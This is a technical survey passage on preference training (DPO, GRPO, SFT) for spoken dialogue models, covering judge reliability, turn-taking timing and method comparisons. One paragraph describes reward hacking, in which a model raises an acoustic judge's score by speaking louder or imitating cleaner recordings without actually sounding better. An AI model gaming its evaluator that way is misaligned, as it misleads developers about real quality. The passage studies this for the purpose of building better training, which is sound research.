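*WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier judge, trained with reinforcement learning on 30,000 scored dialogues. A reply scores 1 if the content is wrong, 3 if only the voice is wrong and 5 if both are right. On unseen dialogues of the same kind, WavReward's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 55.1% for the model it started from. On 120 real dialogues, its accuracy was 80.8%. The scale puts content above voice, so a kind but mistaken answer always scores lower than a correct one in a harsh tone.

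### Closer agreement on meaning than on sound

To label a DPO pair, a judge has to rank replies to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *WavAlign*. For each of two models, they took 40 prompts and sampled about eight spoken answers per prompt, which gave 318 answers from VITA-Audio and 319 from Kimi-Audio. People and five automatic judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, once for meaning and once for sound.

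The table shows the rank correlation between human and machine scores for answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A value of 1 means both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Judge | VITA-Audio, meaning | VITA-Audio, sound | Kimi-Audio, meaning | Kimi-Audio, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
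| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

For both models, every judge agreed with people more closely on meaning than on sound. For Kimi-Audio, the gap shrank when the comparison also covered answers to different prompts. Across all of that model's answers, Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation with people of 0.76 on both meaning and sound. It could separate good speech from bad in general but was less able to rank several attempts at the same reply. For VITA-Audio, the gap stayed wide even across all answers, where the same judge had correlations of 0.76 on meaning and 0.43 on sound.

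The difficulty is partly that these attempts sound alike. For VITA-Audio, the variance of human ratings within a prompt was 1.07 for meaning and only 0.39 for sound. People may have found the recordings hard to rank too, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for agreement between human raters.

Other ways of measuring agreement can make a judge look better. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English, but these compare rankings of whole systems, where mistakes on single replies tend to cancel out. Agreement also depends on which human label the judge is compared with. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations between several speakers, the judge agreed with individual raters 65 to 73% of the time, depending on the quality judged, and with the majority 66 to 82% of the time.

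### How judging errors enter DPO

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose people would prefer one kind of reply 95% of the time, but the judge gives the wrong label on a random 20% of pairs. The share of labels for that reply falls to

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

As with pooled labels, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ equals this share, so the best value of $\beta\Delta$ falls from $\ln 19$, about 2.9, to $\ln(0.77/0.23)$, about 1.2. When several objectives are pooled, training pushes the model least towards the one with the noisiest labels. If judges are less reliable on sound than on meaning, training will favour meaning even when the developer collects equal numbers of pairs for each.

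To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose a developer samples eight replies and pairs the best with the worst by the judge's score, and both human and machine scores follow a normal distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for VITA-Audio's meaning have a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, so people would agree with about 86% of the labels. Its correlation on sound is only 0.15, which would lower agreement to about 62%.

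Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't remove them. If the louder of two otherwise identical recordings wins 57.8% of the labels, the best value of $\beta\Delta$ is $\ln(0.578/0.422)$, or 0.31. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-ratio gap in favour of the louder recording is about 3, however many such pairs there are. An error of the same size on every reply cancels in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated sound about one point lower than people did, but this doesn't affect which of two replies wins.

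A shared bias is hard to notice when the same judge also evaluates the trained model, because training moves the model towards whatever that judge scores highly. Arora and colleagues used UTMOS both to choose pairs and to measure the result. The higher score after training shows that the model improved on UTMOS, but not that listeners would prefer the new voice. In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the reward model and the judge on VStyle, the benchmark for spoken style. They also ran a blind comparison with human raters, which doesn't share this problem.

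A model can also learn to raise an acoustic score without sounding better, for example by speaking louder or imitating a cleaner recording. Ordinary DPO limits this somewhat because the pairs are fixed before training, so the model can't try new ways to raise the score. But the labels already favour any trick that raised scores among the sampled replies. If the developer samples and scores new replies after each round, the model gets more chances to exploit the judge. The collapse of the model for isolating one speaker's voice is a severe example.

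### Reducing the errors

**Score margins.** For DPO, Chen and colleagues averaged each reply's scores for meaning and sound, paired the best of eight replies with the worst, and kept the pair only if their averages differed by at least 0.5 points. Choosing extremes should help. In the calculation above, it raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 86% for meaning and from about 55% to 62% for sound, compared with picking two replies at random. But a margin can't correct the label when the judge wrongly scores the worse reply much higher, and averaging can hide a conflict between the two scores.

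In the human check of SDiaReward, people agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time when the margin between its scores was large and 78.3% of the time when it was small. This is weak support for using margins, because each group had only 20 pairs and the difference could be chance.

A few hundred human labels can improve an automatic judge. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo and colleagues used 315 human-labelled comparisons to identify informative acoustic measures. They converted each of these measures into probabilities for A, B and a tie, and gave them to the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as hints alongside the recordings. On separate test comparisons, macro-F1 averaged over the five qualities rose from 42.3% to 48.5%. The judge's rate of ties also moved closer to the human rate, though it was still too low. The hints didn't improve its overall accuracy in choosing the better recording, which was 71.3% without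 them and 69.9% with them.

They then trained a smaller judge on the machine labels. It chose the better recording in 81.8% of cases where all three listeners agreed, but in only 52.2% where they split two to one. Dropping pairs that people disagree on would therefore remove many of the labels a judge gets wrong, but also some real differences in taste.

A developer can remove much of an automatic judge's position bias by presenting every pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts, though this doubles the number of judgements. Setting all recordings to the same volume removes loudness as a cue. Allowing ties also helps, if the developer drops tied pairs instead of forcing a label.

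Using a different judge for the final test can reveal improvements that exist only in the first judge's scores, but the two judges may share a bias. All five judges that compared recordings favoured louder ones, so replacing one with another wouldn't have exposed that bias. Listeners are a better check if they hear the conversation and answer the question the developer cares about. Girard and colleagues found that the ranking of systems depended on the question asked. Differences between the voices of one system were also about three quarters as large as differences between systems, so results from a single voice may depend more on that voice than on the training.

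## Preferences about when to speak

A turn-based model answers when the user's turn ends, so the developer sets the timing in advance. A full-duplex model has to choose what to do in every frame, even while the user is talking. It can stay silent, start an answer, stop because the user has cut in, or give a brief acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" (a backchannel) without taking over. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for these models, distinguishes eight actions that underlie the two visible states of speaking and silence, including taking a turn, holding the floor, stopping and interrupting.

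### Why timing is hard to label

Moshi generates one text token per 80-millisecond frame, and a padding token means that no new word starts. To stay silent, it must therefore generate a run of padding tokens. Suppose a user says "I need a train to", thinks for 1.2 seconds, and adds "Leeds". If the model has a 5% chance of starting to speak in each frame, it stays silent through all 15 frames of the pause with probability $0.95^{15}$, about 0.46, so it interrupts more than half the time. To interrupt only 5% of the time, it needs a chance of about 0.34% per frame. But with that same chance after "Leeds", the median wait for an answer is 16 seconds.

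Training a spoken dialogue model only for patience or only for speed improves one and worsens the other. To improve both, the model has to use the user's words and intonation to tell a pause from the end of a turn. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off in supervised training, where adding Fisher, a collection of fast-paced telephone calls, made the model answer sooner but mistake more pauses for the end of a turn.

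Preference pairs are also harder to define for spoken conversation than for text chat, where the input ends with the user's message. In speech, the two sides overlap, an acknowledgement can fall in the middle of a sentence, and a missing answer has no starting point. Whoever builds the pair has to pick a moment, treat everything before it as the input, and compare two continuations that may both contain silence. The block-by-block DPO of Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by judging only the words of complete replies.

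### Pairs from real conversations with Moshi

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built more than 150,000 pairs from the public's conversations with Moshi. They worked in five steps:

1. People talked to Moshi about whatever they liked.
2. Whisper transcribed the conversations with a time for each word. The team then deleted the users' audio for privacy.
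3. A text model, Mistral Large 2, scored Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, instruction-following, tone, interruption and unresponsiveness. A low score marked a reply as a problem. Text models can't always judge timestamps reliably, so a program also looked for interruptions and long silences.
4. Mistral wrote a better reply if the content was at fault. If Moshi had interrupted, the chosen reply was usually the same one, moved to after the user's sentence. If Moshi had failed to answer, Mistral wrote an answer, and the rejected continuation was the silence.
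5. A synthesiser recreated the user's side from the transcript, with every word at its original time, and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice.

Using one pair per context gave 154,301 pairs. About 57% had only a timing problem, 20% only a content problem and 23% both. Of the timing-only pairs, 82% involved a failure to answer and 18% an interruption.

#### Text tokens only

Wu and colleagues used a length-normalised form of DPO:

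$$\ell = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h^T_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h^T_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Here $h^T_\theta$ is the log-ratio over the text tokens, $|y|$ is the length of the reply in tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.3. Moshi's text stream includes the padding tokens, so this loss covers timing as well as wording.

They also tried adding the speech tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions and on two safety tests, one of which also checks that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests.

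| Loss | Questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1% | 70.9% |
| DPO on text tokens | 39.2% | 77.8% |
| DPO on text and speech tokens, one loss | 35.5% | 69.7% |
| DPO on text and speech tokens, two losses | 35.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO on text tokens, SFT on speech tokens | 34.3% | 78.3% |

Every version that trained the speech tokens answered fewer questions correctly than the original model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies were better in content and timing but not necessarily in sound. Interference between text and speech tokens may also have contributed. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) reports that the gradients for text and speech conflict in the deep layers of a full-duplex model, though it measured them in supervised training.

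The choice of algorithm mattered too. Plain DPO, which does not divide by length, raised accuracy on the questions by only 0.1 points, to 36.2%, and the safety score to 75.4%. SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 38.2% accuracy and a safety score of 73.1%. APO-Zero, which trains on each log-ratio separately instead of on their difference, reached 39.0% and 77.9%, practically the same as length-normalised DPO. Some runs peaked about 30% of the way through a single pass over the data, so it was easy to train for too long.

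#### Mixing content and timing pairs

The last column of the next table shows how many words Moshi produces before its text stream reaches 20 padding tokens. A high number indicates long or hurried speech.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Questions | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
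| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6% | 76.6% | 87.0 |
| All pairs | 154,301 | 39.8% | 77.8% | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

The pairs about silence account for nearly all the gain in accuracy and safety. But a strong text model wrote their chosen replies, so these pairs teach Moshi what to say as well as when to speak. They also outnumber the content pairs by more than two to one. The table therefore doesn't show that timing labels are more useful than content labels.

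In every silence pair, the preferred response is to talk rather than stay silent, so the model trained on these pairs alone produced four times as many words as the original. Wu and colleagues cut the number of silence pairs in the final mix, so that 73% of pairs had a content problem and most of the rest were interruptions. The model trained on this mix still talked much more than the original. For live conversations, they also used a padding multiplier of 2, presumably to make silence more likely.

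The pairs transferred only partly to a version of Moshi with a different but similar voice. Its safety score rose from 66.2% to 77.2% and its accuracy by one point. But its word count also rose, from 19.3 to 91.3, and its word error rate went from 3.8% to 5.9%. The voice in the training conversations didn't match the model's own, which may have caused this.

People talked to the original and the trained model for four hours each, and annotators rated transcripts of 99 conversations per model. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In those of 90 and 120 seconds, it still scored higher for engagement, but the other ratings were mixed. Most pairs concern the first problem in a conversation, so the training covered later turns less well. There is little evidence that these pairs improved timing itself, because the annotators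 only read the conversations and none of the automatic tests measured how often the model interrupted or how long it took to answer.

### Trading thinking time against accuracy

A model can also keep the user waiting because it is reasoning. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, researchers at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin trained Moshi to write out its reasoning in the text stream before it spoke. This made it 2.4 times as accurate on average but delayed the answer, so they taught it to start reasoning before the question ended.

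A question such as "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?" is complete after "France". To find such points, they defined the completeness of a question after $p$ of its $N$ words as

$$\zeta(p) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(X_N \,\|\, X_p)}{\mathrm{KL}(X_N \,\|\, X_0)}$$

where $X_p$ is the probability that a separate language model gives to the reasoning and the answer after hearing $p$ words. The value is 0 before the question starts and 1 at its end. In the SFT examples, reasoning began once $\zeta$ passed a threshold, such as 0.75. The resulting model tended to begin even earlier than its examples, by almost half a second at that threshold, and often failed to revise its reasoning when later words changed the question.

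DPO addressed both faults. The researchers made the SFT model start reasoning early, sampled several attempts at each question, and built two kinds of preference pair. In correctness pairs, the preferred attempt has the right answer and the rejected one has a wrong answer. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on every test and brought the start of reasoning to within about an eighth of a second of the target, but made answers slightly slower. In length pairs, the preferred attempt is correct and needs less reasoning. The table shows their effect, with delays converted from tokens to seconds.

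| Test | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | Delay, SFT | Delay, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science | 62.8% | 65.4% | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Hard science | 43.2% | 46.0% | 4.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Social situations | 45.1% | 45.3% | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Physical situations | 40.7% | 46.0% | 3.7 s | 1.5 s |
| School mathematics | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1 s | 3.9 s |
| General knowledge | 56.2% | 56.9% | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |

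The paper's main claim is a 70% cut in delay without loss of accuracy. Three of the six tests exceed that figure, but the average cut is about 60%. The baseline for accuracy is an SFT model that already started reasoning before the question ended. A version that heard the whole question first scored 77.7% on easy science, against 65.4% for the model trained with DPO, so DPO recovered only a little of the accuracy lost by starting early.

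These pairs work because correctness comes first. A preference for short reasoning alone would reward a quick wrong answer.

### How timing rewards damaged the words

DPO was also one of the first methods applied to interruptions and acknowledgements. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2026) describes how SALMONN-omni was trained with DPO after SFT, and how a later method, ORISE, replaced DPO with online reinforcement learning. Several studies in 2026 turned to GRPO.

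Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPIRin* that rewarding a model only for its timing can make its replies worse. Their reward was the share of the model's utterances that overlapped the user by at most one second, multiplied by the share that began within a second of the user finishing. When they trained Moshi on this reward with ordinary GRPO, it answered more finished turns but also talked through more pauses. GPT-4o's rating of its replies after an interruption fell from 3.89 to 3.25. In one case, the user suggested talking about exercise routines, and the model rambled about a friend's dog and kept repeating "you know".

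Such a reward depends only on when the model speaks, but GRPO applies it to every text token. Suppose one sampled reply starts after 0.2 seconds and rambles, while another starts after 1.5 seconds and answers the question. The first gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1. Training then makes the rambling words more likely and the sensible ones less likely. A penalty for diverging from the reference model should limit the damage, but Hsiao and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001.

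Reproducing human conversations wasn't a safe alternative. SFT on the same 43 hours of recordings cut the rating to 0.44.

### Separating when to speak from what to say

ASPIRin groups the text tokens into two classes, padding and everything else, and trains only the choice between them. Penalising a late reply then makes the model less likely to wait, without changing the relative probabilities of the words. The rating stayed at 3.73, and 5.4% of word pairs were repeated, compared with 11.7% under ordinary GRPO. Timing improved modestly. The delay after an interruption fell from 1.16 to 0.99 seconds, but the model talked through pauses about as often as before.

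DuplexPO, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the full set of tokens but limits where training happens. It uses short windows from recorded human conversations, running from one second before a person speaks to two seconds after they stop. The model produces four continuations for each window, and the reward compares their timing with the person's. For the start of a turn, the reward is

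$$R_{\text{on}} = e^{-\tau^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is how late or early the model starts and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance, which is stricter for early starts. Other terms reward well-placed acknowledgements and penalise talking on after an interruption.

On recordings of hesitant speakers, DuplexPO cut the model's average delay before speaking from 7.3 to 0.24 seconds. When the model started speaking, it interrupted the user 5% of the time, down from 8%. Its scores on all eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following rose slightly. SFT on the same human conversations nearly doubled the delay, to 14.2 seconds.

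#### Adding a reward for content

Ohashi and colleagues, who work at Gradium and at Kyutai, the laboratory that built Moshi, took a different approach and rewarded good content directly. Each training example is a short recording of one of four behaviours, with its own reward:

- **Pauses:** a penalty if the model speaks while the user hesitates.
- **Turn-taking:** a higher reward the sooner the model answers a finished turn.
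- **Acknowledgements:** a score for matching the moments at which a person gave one.
- **Interruptions:** a higher reward the sooner the model responds once the user has finished cutting in.

The method never sums these four rewards, so their balance depends on the mix of examples, as it does when a developer pools preference pairs. For turn-taking and interruptions, a text model also scores the transcript for relevance and naturalness. The method normalises the timing and content scores separately within each group of replies, then adds the two advantages with equal weight. In the example above, the quick rambling reply gets +1 for timing and −1 for content. These cancel, so training no longer reinforces the reply.

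After training on Seamless Interaction, a set of recorded conversations, Moshi answered 95.8% of finished turns, up from 73.9%, and talked through 46.3% of natural pauses, down from 52.8%. Its delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 to 0.41 seconds, and the rating of its replies rose from 3.44 to 3.63 out of 5.

Removing one reward at a time from a version trained on Fisher showed trade-offs between the goals. Without the pause examples, the model talked through 74% of pauses instead of 42%. Without the turn-taking examples, it talked through 29% of pauses but took 0.30 seconds to answer instead of 0.12. Without the content score, the rating fell from 3.58 to 3.05.

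Training on Fisher also lowered the score on safety tasks of PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi with an adjustable role and voice, from 3.26 to 3.00. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that the cooperative style of Fisher's telephone calls made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on Seamless didn't cause this drop.

#### HiPLEX: separate signals and a content reward

Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HIPLEX*, combine the two approaches. They write the probability of a word $v$ as a product:

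$$\pi(v) = \pi^{\text{control}}(\text{speak}) \times \pi^{\text{content}}(v \mid \text{speak})$$

Timing rewards train the first factor and a content reward trains the second. Each timing reward affects only selected frames. For example, if an answer comes late, training discourages the waiting before it but not the start of the answer. A fixed window, as in DuplexPO, would penalise both.

After multi-objective preference optimisation, Moshi talked through 30.6% of natural pauses, compared with 45.4% for the paper's reproduction of Ohashi and colleagues' method, and its delay after an interruption was 0.44 seconds instead of 0.66. Without the content reward, the rating of its replies fell from 4.08 to 2.33. Separating timing from content was therefore not enough to preserve the quality of the replies, because the same weights produce both.

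However, ordinary GRPO without a content reward scored 3.86 in this study, so the collapse that Hsiao and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. Jung and colleagues trained HiPLEX with four times the learning rate they used for GRPO, which may explain part of the difference.

The results on PersonaPlex were mixed. HiPLEX cut the share of natural pauses it talked through from 44.4% to 21.8%, but it answered only 71.4% of finished turns, compared with 88.2% under GRPO. With the settings used for Moshi, it went almost silent.

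Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even though three of these four used the same benchmark. Hsiao and colleagues found that Moshi talked through 98.5% of synthetic pauses, but 46.7% when they let it run for three seconds before the user spoke. Ohashi and colleagues reported 30.7% for their trained model, but Jung and colleagues measured 100% when they tested the released version without added silence.

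### What DPO still offers

Li and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, using the same windows and rewards. For DPO, they paired the highest-reward continuation with the lowest-reward one.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in start time, Fisher | 0.98 s | 0.81 s | 0.69 s |
| Error in start time, Seamless | 1.22 s | 1.00 s | 1.03 s |
| Ended turns in time, Fisher | 92.1% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
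| Ended turns in time, Seamless | 78.5% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Ended acknowledgements in time, Fisher | 57.1% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Starts that interrupted a hesitant speaker | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Gave way to a hesitant speaker | 64.8% | 93.3% | 100% |

DPO taught the model when to start nearly as well as GRPO did, but was clearly worse at teaching it when to stop. Li and colleagues argue that this is because each DPO pair uses only the two extremes of the four continuations, while GRPO learns from all four. They compare DPO and GRPO only on measures of timing, so it isn't clear which better preserves the content.

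The case for DPO is stronger when the reward is hard to write as a rule. Ohashi and colleagues acknowledge that each of their rules took manual work and that the approach gets harder as the number of behaviours grows. A rule can check whether an "uh-huh" came at the right moment, but not whether it was a tactless response to news of a death. A listener comparing it with a better response could easily label the pair. Pairs can also come from real users' complaints and from failures in their conversations, as they did for Wu and colleagues. However, fixed pairs cover only the old model's mistakes, so they miss new ones such as Moshi's talkativeness, which the pairs themselves had encouraged.

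Some timing problems may not need preference training. Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, added a small predictor that reads the model's internal state and triggers an acknowledgement when its probability passes an adjustable threshold. Listeners rated these acknowledgements about as highly as real ones.

DPO could also adopt the separation used in reinforcement learning. Take the user who pauses for 15 frames before "Leeds". The chosen continuation stays silent throughout, and the rejected one starts to speak in the fifth frame. A developer could compute the log-ratios from the choice between speaking and silence alone, and stop counting once the rejected continuation has started. If training lowers the chance of speaking from 5% to 1% per frame, the log-ratio gap is

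$$15\ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} - \left(4\ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} + \ln\frac{0.01}{0.05}\right) \approx 2.06$$

About 1.6 of this comes from the one frame in which the rejected continuation interrupts, and none of it from the words. The dataset would also need pairs in which the user has finished speaking and silence is the rejected choice, because otherwise the model could keep lowering the loss by never speaking.

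## DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Few studies train one spoken dialogue model with SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning and then test every version on several objectives. *WavAlign*, by Chen and colleagues, is the broadest comparison so far. They trained VITA-Audio, which interleaves text and speech tokens, and Kimi-Audio, which generates them in parallel.

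The training set has 13,510 spoken requests, most of them about knowledge, mathematics or general instructions. Only 201 ask for a particular emotion, volume or speed, another 599 depend on recognising one in the user's voice, and 1,000 are expressive dialogues. The test benchmarks were VoiceBench and OpenAudioBench, which score the text of the replies, and VStyle, which scores the speech.

### One signal for hundreds of tokens

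A preference is a single judgement about a whole reply, and a spoken reply has many tokens. The model in *Step-Audio-AQAA* produces 41.7 speech tokens a second, so a ten-second reply contains 417 speech tokens and perhaps 35 text tokens. SFT on that reply gives the model about 450 targets, one at each position, whereas a DPO pair only shows which of two replies is better.

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair, with the contexts left out, is

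$$\nabla \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -c\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Every token in both replies has the same weight $c$, which is 0.05 at the start of training if $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose the rejected reply lost because the voice stumbled for half a second. The stumble takes up about 21 speech tokens, but training pushes down the probability of all 417 in the reply. The pushes on the other 396 should mostly cancel out over many pairs, because similar sounds also occur in chosen replies. Until then, they shift the voice more or less at random.

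To look for this problem, Chen and colleagues calculated separate gradients for the text and speech tokens at each logged step and compared their directions. The cosine between the two was near zero on average but varied widely. A step that improves the words therefore has little effect on the voice on average, although any single step can help or harm it. Under DPO and GRPO, the text tokens contributed most of the gradient's magnitude.

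Chen and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the probability of individual tokens. SFT made large, consistent changes throughout the reply, while preference training made smaller, more local ones. Their comparison of judges with people showed that labels are less reliable for sound than for meaning. From these findings, they conclude that preference training should be used for the text tokens and SFT for the voice.

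Text doesn't always dominate the gradients. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite imbalance in supervised training of a model that generates speech, music and sound effects. The model produces 16 audio tokens per frame. The summed loss on 15 of them would have been about ten times as large as the loss on text and the remaining audio token, so the developers cut the weight of that summed loss from 1.0 to 0.1 before letting it change the main network. The balance depends on the loss, the number of tokens and whether the developer sums or averages over them.

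### SFT and DPO on VITA-Audio

Chen and colleagues built each DPO pair from the best and worst of eight of the model's own replies. The table shows VITA-Audio's results for the goals closest to those in this field. VStyle scores range from 1 to 5, and the others are percentages.

| Goal and test | Original | SFT | DPO, text tokens | DPO, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented questions (SD-QA) | 29.2 | 27.6 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
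| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 26.2 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 22.6 |
| Empathy (VStyle) | 4.01 | 3.42 | 4.38 | 1.05 |
| Style instructions (VStyle) | 1.76 | 2.29 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) | 94.1 | 99.2 | 71.3 | 65.0 |

DPO on text tokens scores highest on accented questions, instruction-following and empathy, while SFT scores highest on style instructions and refusals. SFT's lead on style makes sense because obeying an instruction like "say it in a whisper" depends on speech tokens, which text-only DPO never trains directly. DPO on all tokens does very poorly on voice, with an empathy score close to the lowest possible.

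DPO on all tokens also worsened the content of VITA-Audio's answers. The model's average on OpenAudioBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning, fell from 55.0 to 35.1, compared with 50.7 after SFT and 54.4 after text-only DPO. Chen and colleagues think SFT lowered the score because a fairly small dataset had to cover many unrelated skills, so training partly overwrote what the model already knew.

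The fall in refusals is the most worrying result for text-only DPO. Only 74 of the training requests come from sets of unsafe questions, so the pairs contained little about refusing. The labels may also have discouraged refusals, because one of the judge prompts in *WavAlign* tests whether an answer evades the question, as a refusal does. But GRPO used the same kind of judge and barely changed the refusal rate, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

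#### What the pairs rewarded

The preference labels were based on the average of each reply's scores for meaning and sound, but text-only DPO used them to train only the text tokens. If one reply scores 3 for meaning and 5 for sound, and another scores 4 and 3, the first is preferred by 4 to 3.5, which just meets the minimum margin of 0.5. Text-only DPO then trains the model towards the reply with the worse words. Pairs labelled by meaning alone might have given better results.

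The same mismatch limits what the failure of all-token DPO can prove. The two replies in a pair usually differed in words as well as voice, so DPO penalised speech tokens for faults in the text. Arora and colleagues avoided this on Switchboard by keeping the words fixed, and training on their speech-token pairs improved audio quality and intelligibility. However, Wu and colleagues also found that Moshi answered fewer questions correctly when DPO included its speech tokens, so the risk isn't limited to VITA-Audio.

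The results for Kimi-Audio partly support this. DPO on all tokens lowered the model's empathy score from 3.67 to 2.10, its score for style instructions from 2.31 to 1.55, and its refusal rate from 100% to 88.5%. But Chen and colleagues report no text-only DPO results for Kimi-Audio, so text-only DPO's lead on three goals comes from one training run on one model.

### GRPO on the same requests

During GRPO training, the model produced four replies to each request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the audio of each. The next table gives VITA-Audio's results for GRPO and for the hybrid method that Chen and colleagues propose.

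| Goal and test | GRPO, text tokens | GRPO, all tokens | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented questions (SD-QA) | 31.3 | 29.9 | 31.5 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 30.2 | 29.4 | 32.5 |
| Empathy (VStyle) | 4.02 | 3.95 | 4.44 |
| Style instructions (VStyle) | 1.93 | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (OpenAudioBench) | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |

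On text tokens, GRPO produced smaller gains and smaller losses than DPO. DPO did better on instruction-following and empathy, while GRPO did better on style instructions, knowledge and especially refusals. Both averaged 2.56 over all four parts of VStyle, compared with 2.55 for the original model.

Spreading one signal thinly over hundreds of speech tokens can't on its own explain why DPO lowered VITA-Audio's VStyle average so much more than GRPO did. GRPO on all tokens also spreads its signal this way, but the average fell only from 2.55 to 2.43, while with DPO it fell to 1.22.

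DPO's fixed training data and its loss function probably also contributed. DPO keeps using recordings from the old model, whereas GRPO scores new replies throughout training and so can correct a voice that has started to drift. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so both recordings can become much less likely while the loss keeps falling. An SFT term on the chosen reply would oppose this, but the DPO loss in *WavAlign* doesn't include one. GRPO, by contrast, limits how far each update can go and penalises divergence from the reference model.

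Chen and colleagues also tried SFT followed by GRPO, a common order in practice. The combination did worse than either method alone, averaging 47.4 on OpenAudioBench and scoring only 22.5% on accented questions. The SFT stage had already weakened the model's answers, and GRPO didn't reverse this.

### Mixing SFT and GRPO

The hybrid method runs both kinds of training at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

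SFT covers all tokens and keeps the voice stable. GRPO covers the text tokens only. The mixture resembles the DPO and SFT loss for the Japanese speech model, except that the weight $\lambda_t$ changes during training. Its raw value depends on the rewards $R$ of the four replies:

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}} = 0.8\;\sigma\big(k(R_{\max}-3)\big)\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{4}$$

The sigmoid is high when the best reply, with reward $R_{\max}$, scores above 3, and the constant $k$ controls how sharply the sigmoid rises. The variance is high when the replies differ in quality, and 4 is the largest variance possible on a scale from 1 to 5. GRPO therefore gets more weight when at least one reply is good and the judge scores the replies differently. SFT always gets at least a fifth of the total weight.

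Suppose $k$ is 1 and the four replies score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The variance is 1.25, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the raw weight is $0.8 \times 0.88 \times 0.31 = 0.22$. If all four replies score 4, the raw weight is zero, because equal scores don't show which words are better. Training smooths out such jumps by adding a tenth of the new raw weight to nine tenths of the previous smoothed weight.

On VITA-Audio, the hybrid was the best or close to the best for every goal in the tables, slightly behind text-only DPO on instruction-following and slightly behind SFT on style instructions and refusals. On Kimi-Audio, it raised accuracy on accented questions from 63.1% to 67.9%, instruction-following from 61.1% to 66.8% and empathy from 3.67 to 4.15. It also raised the score for style instructions from 2.31 to 2.52, but SFT alone reached 2.58.

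#### Which part of the hybrid matters

Chen and colleagues changed one feature of the method at a time. In the table, "Reasoning" is the average of four parts of VoiceBench, including instruction-following, and "Voice" is the average VStyle score. The first three rows show averages of scores from the main comparison.

| Training of VITA-Audio | Reasoning | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 2.55 |
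| SFT only | 50.0 | 2.59 |
| GRPO only, text tokens | 53.1 | 2.56 |
| Half SFT, half GRPO on all tokens | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| Half SFT, half GRPO on text tokens | 52.6 | 2.60 |
| 70% SFT, 30% GRPO on text tokens | 49.9 | 2.72 |
| Adaptive weight, GRPO on all tokens | 48.8 | 2.50 |
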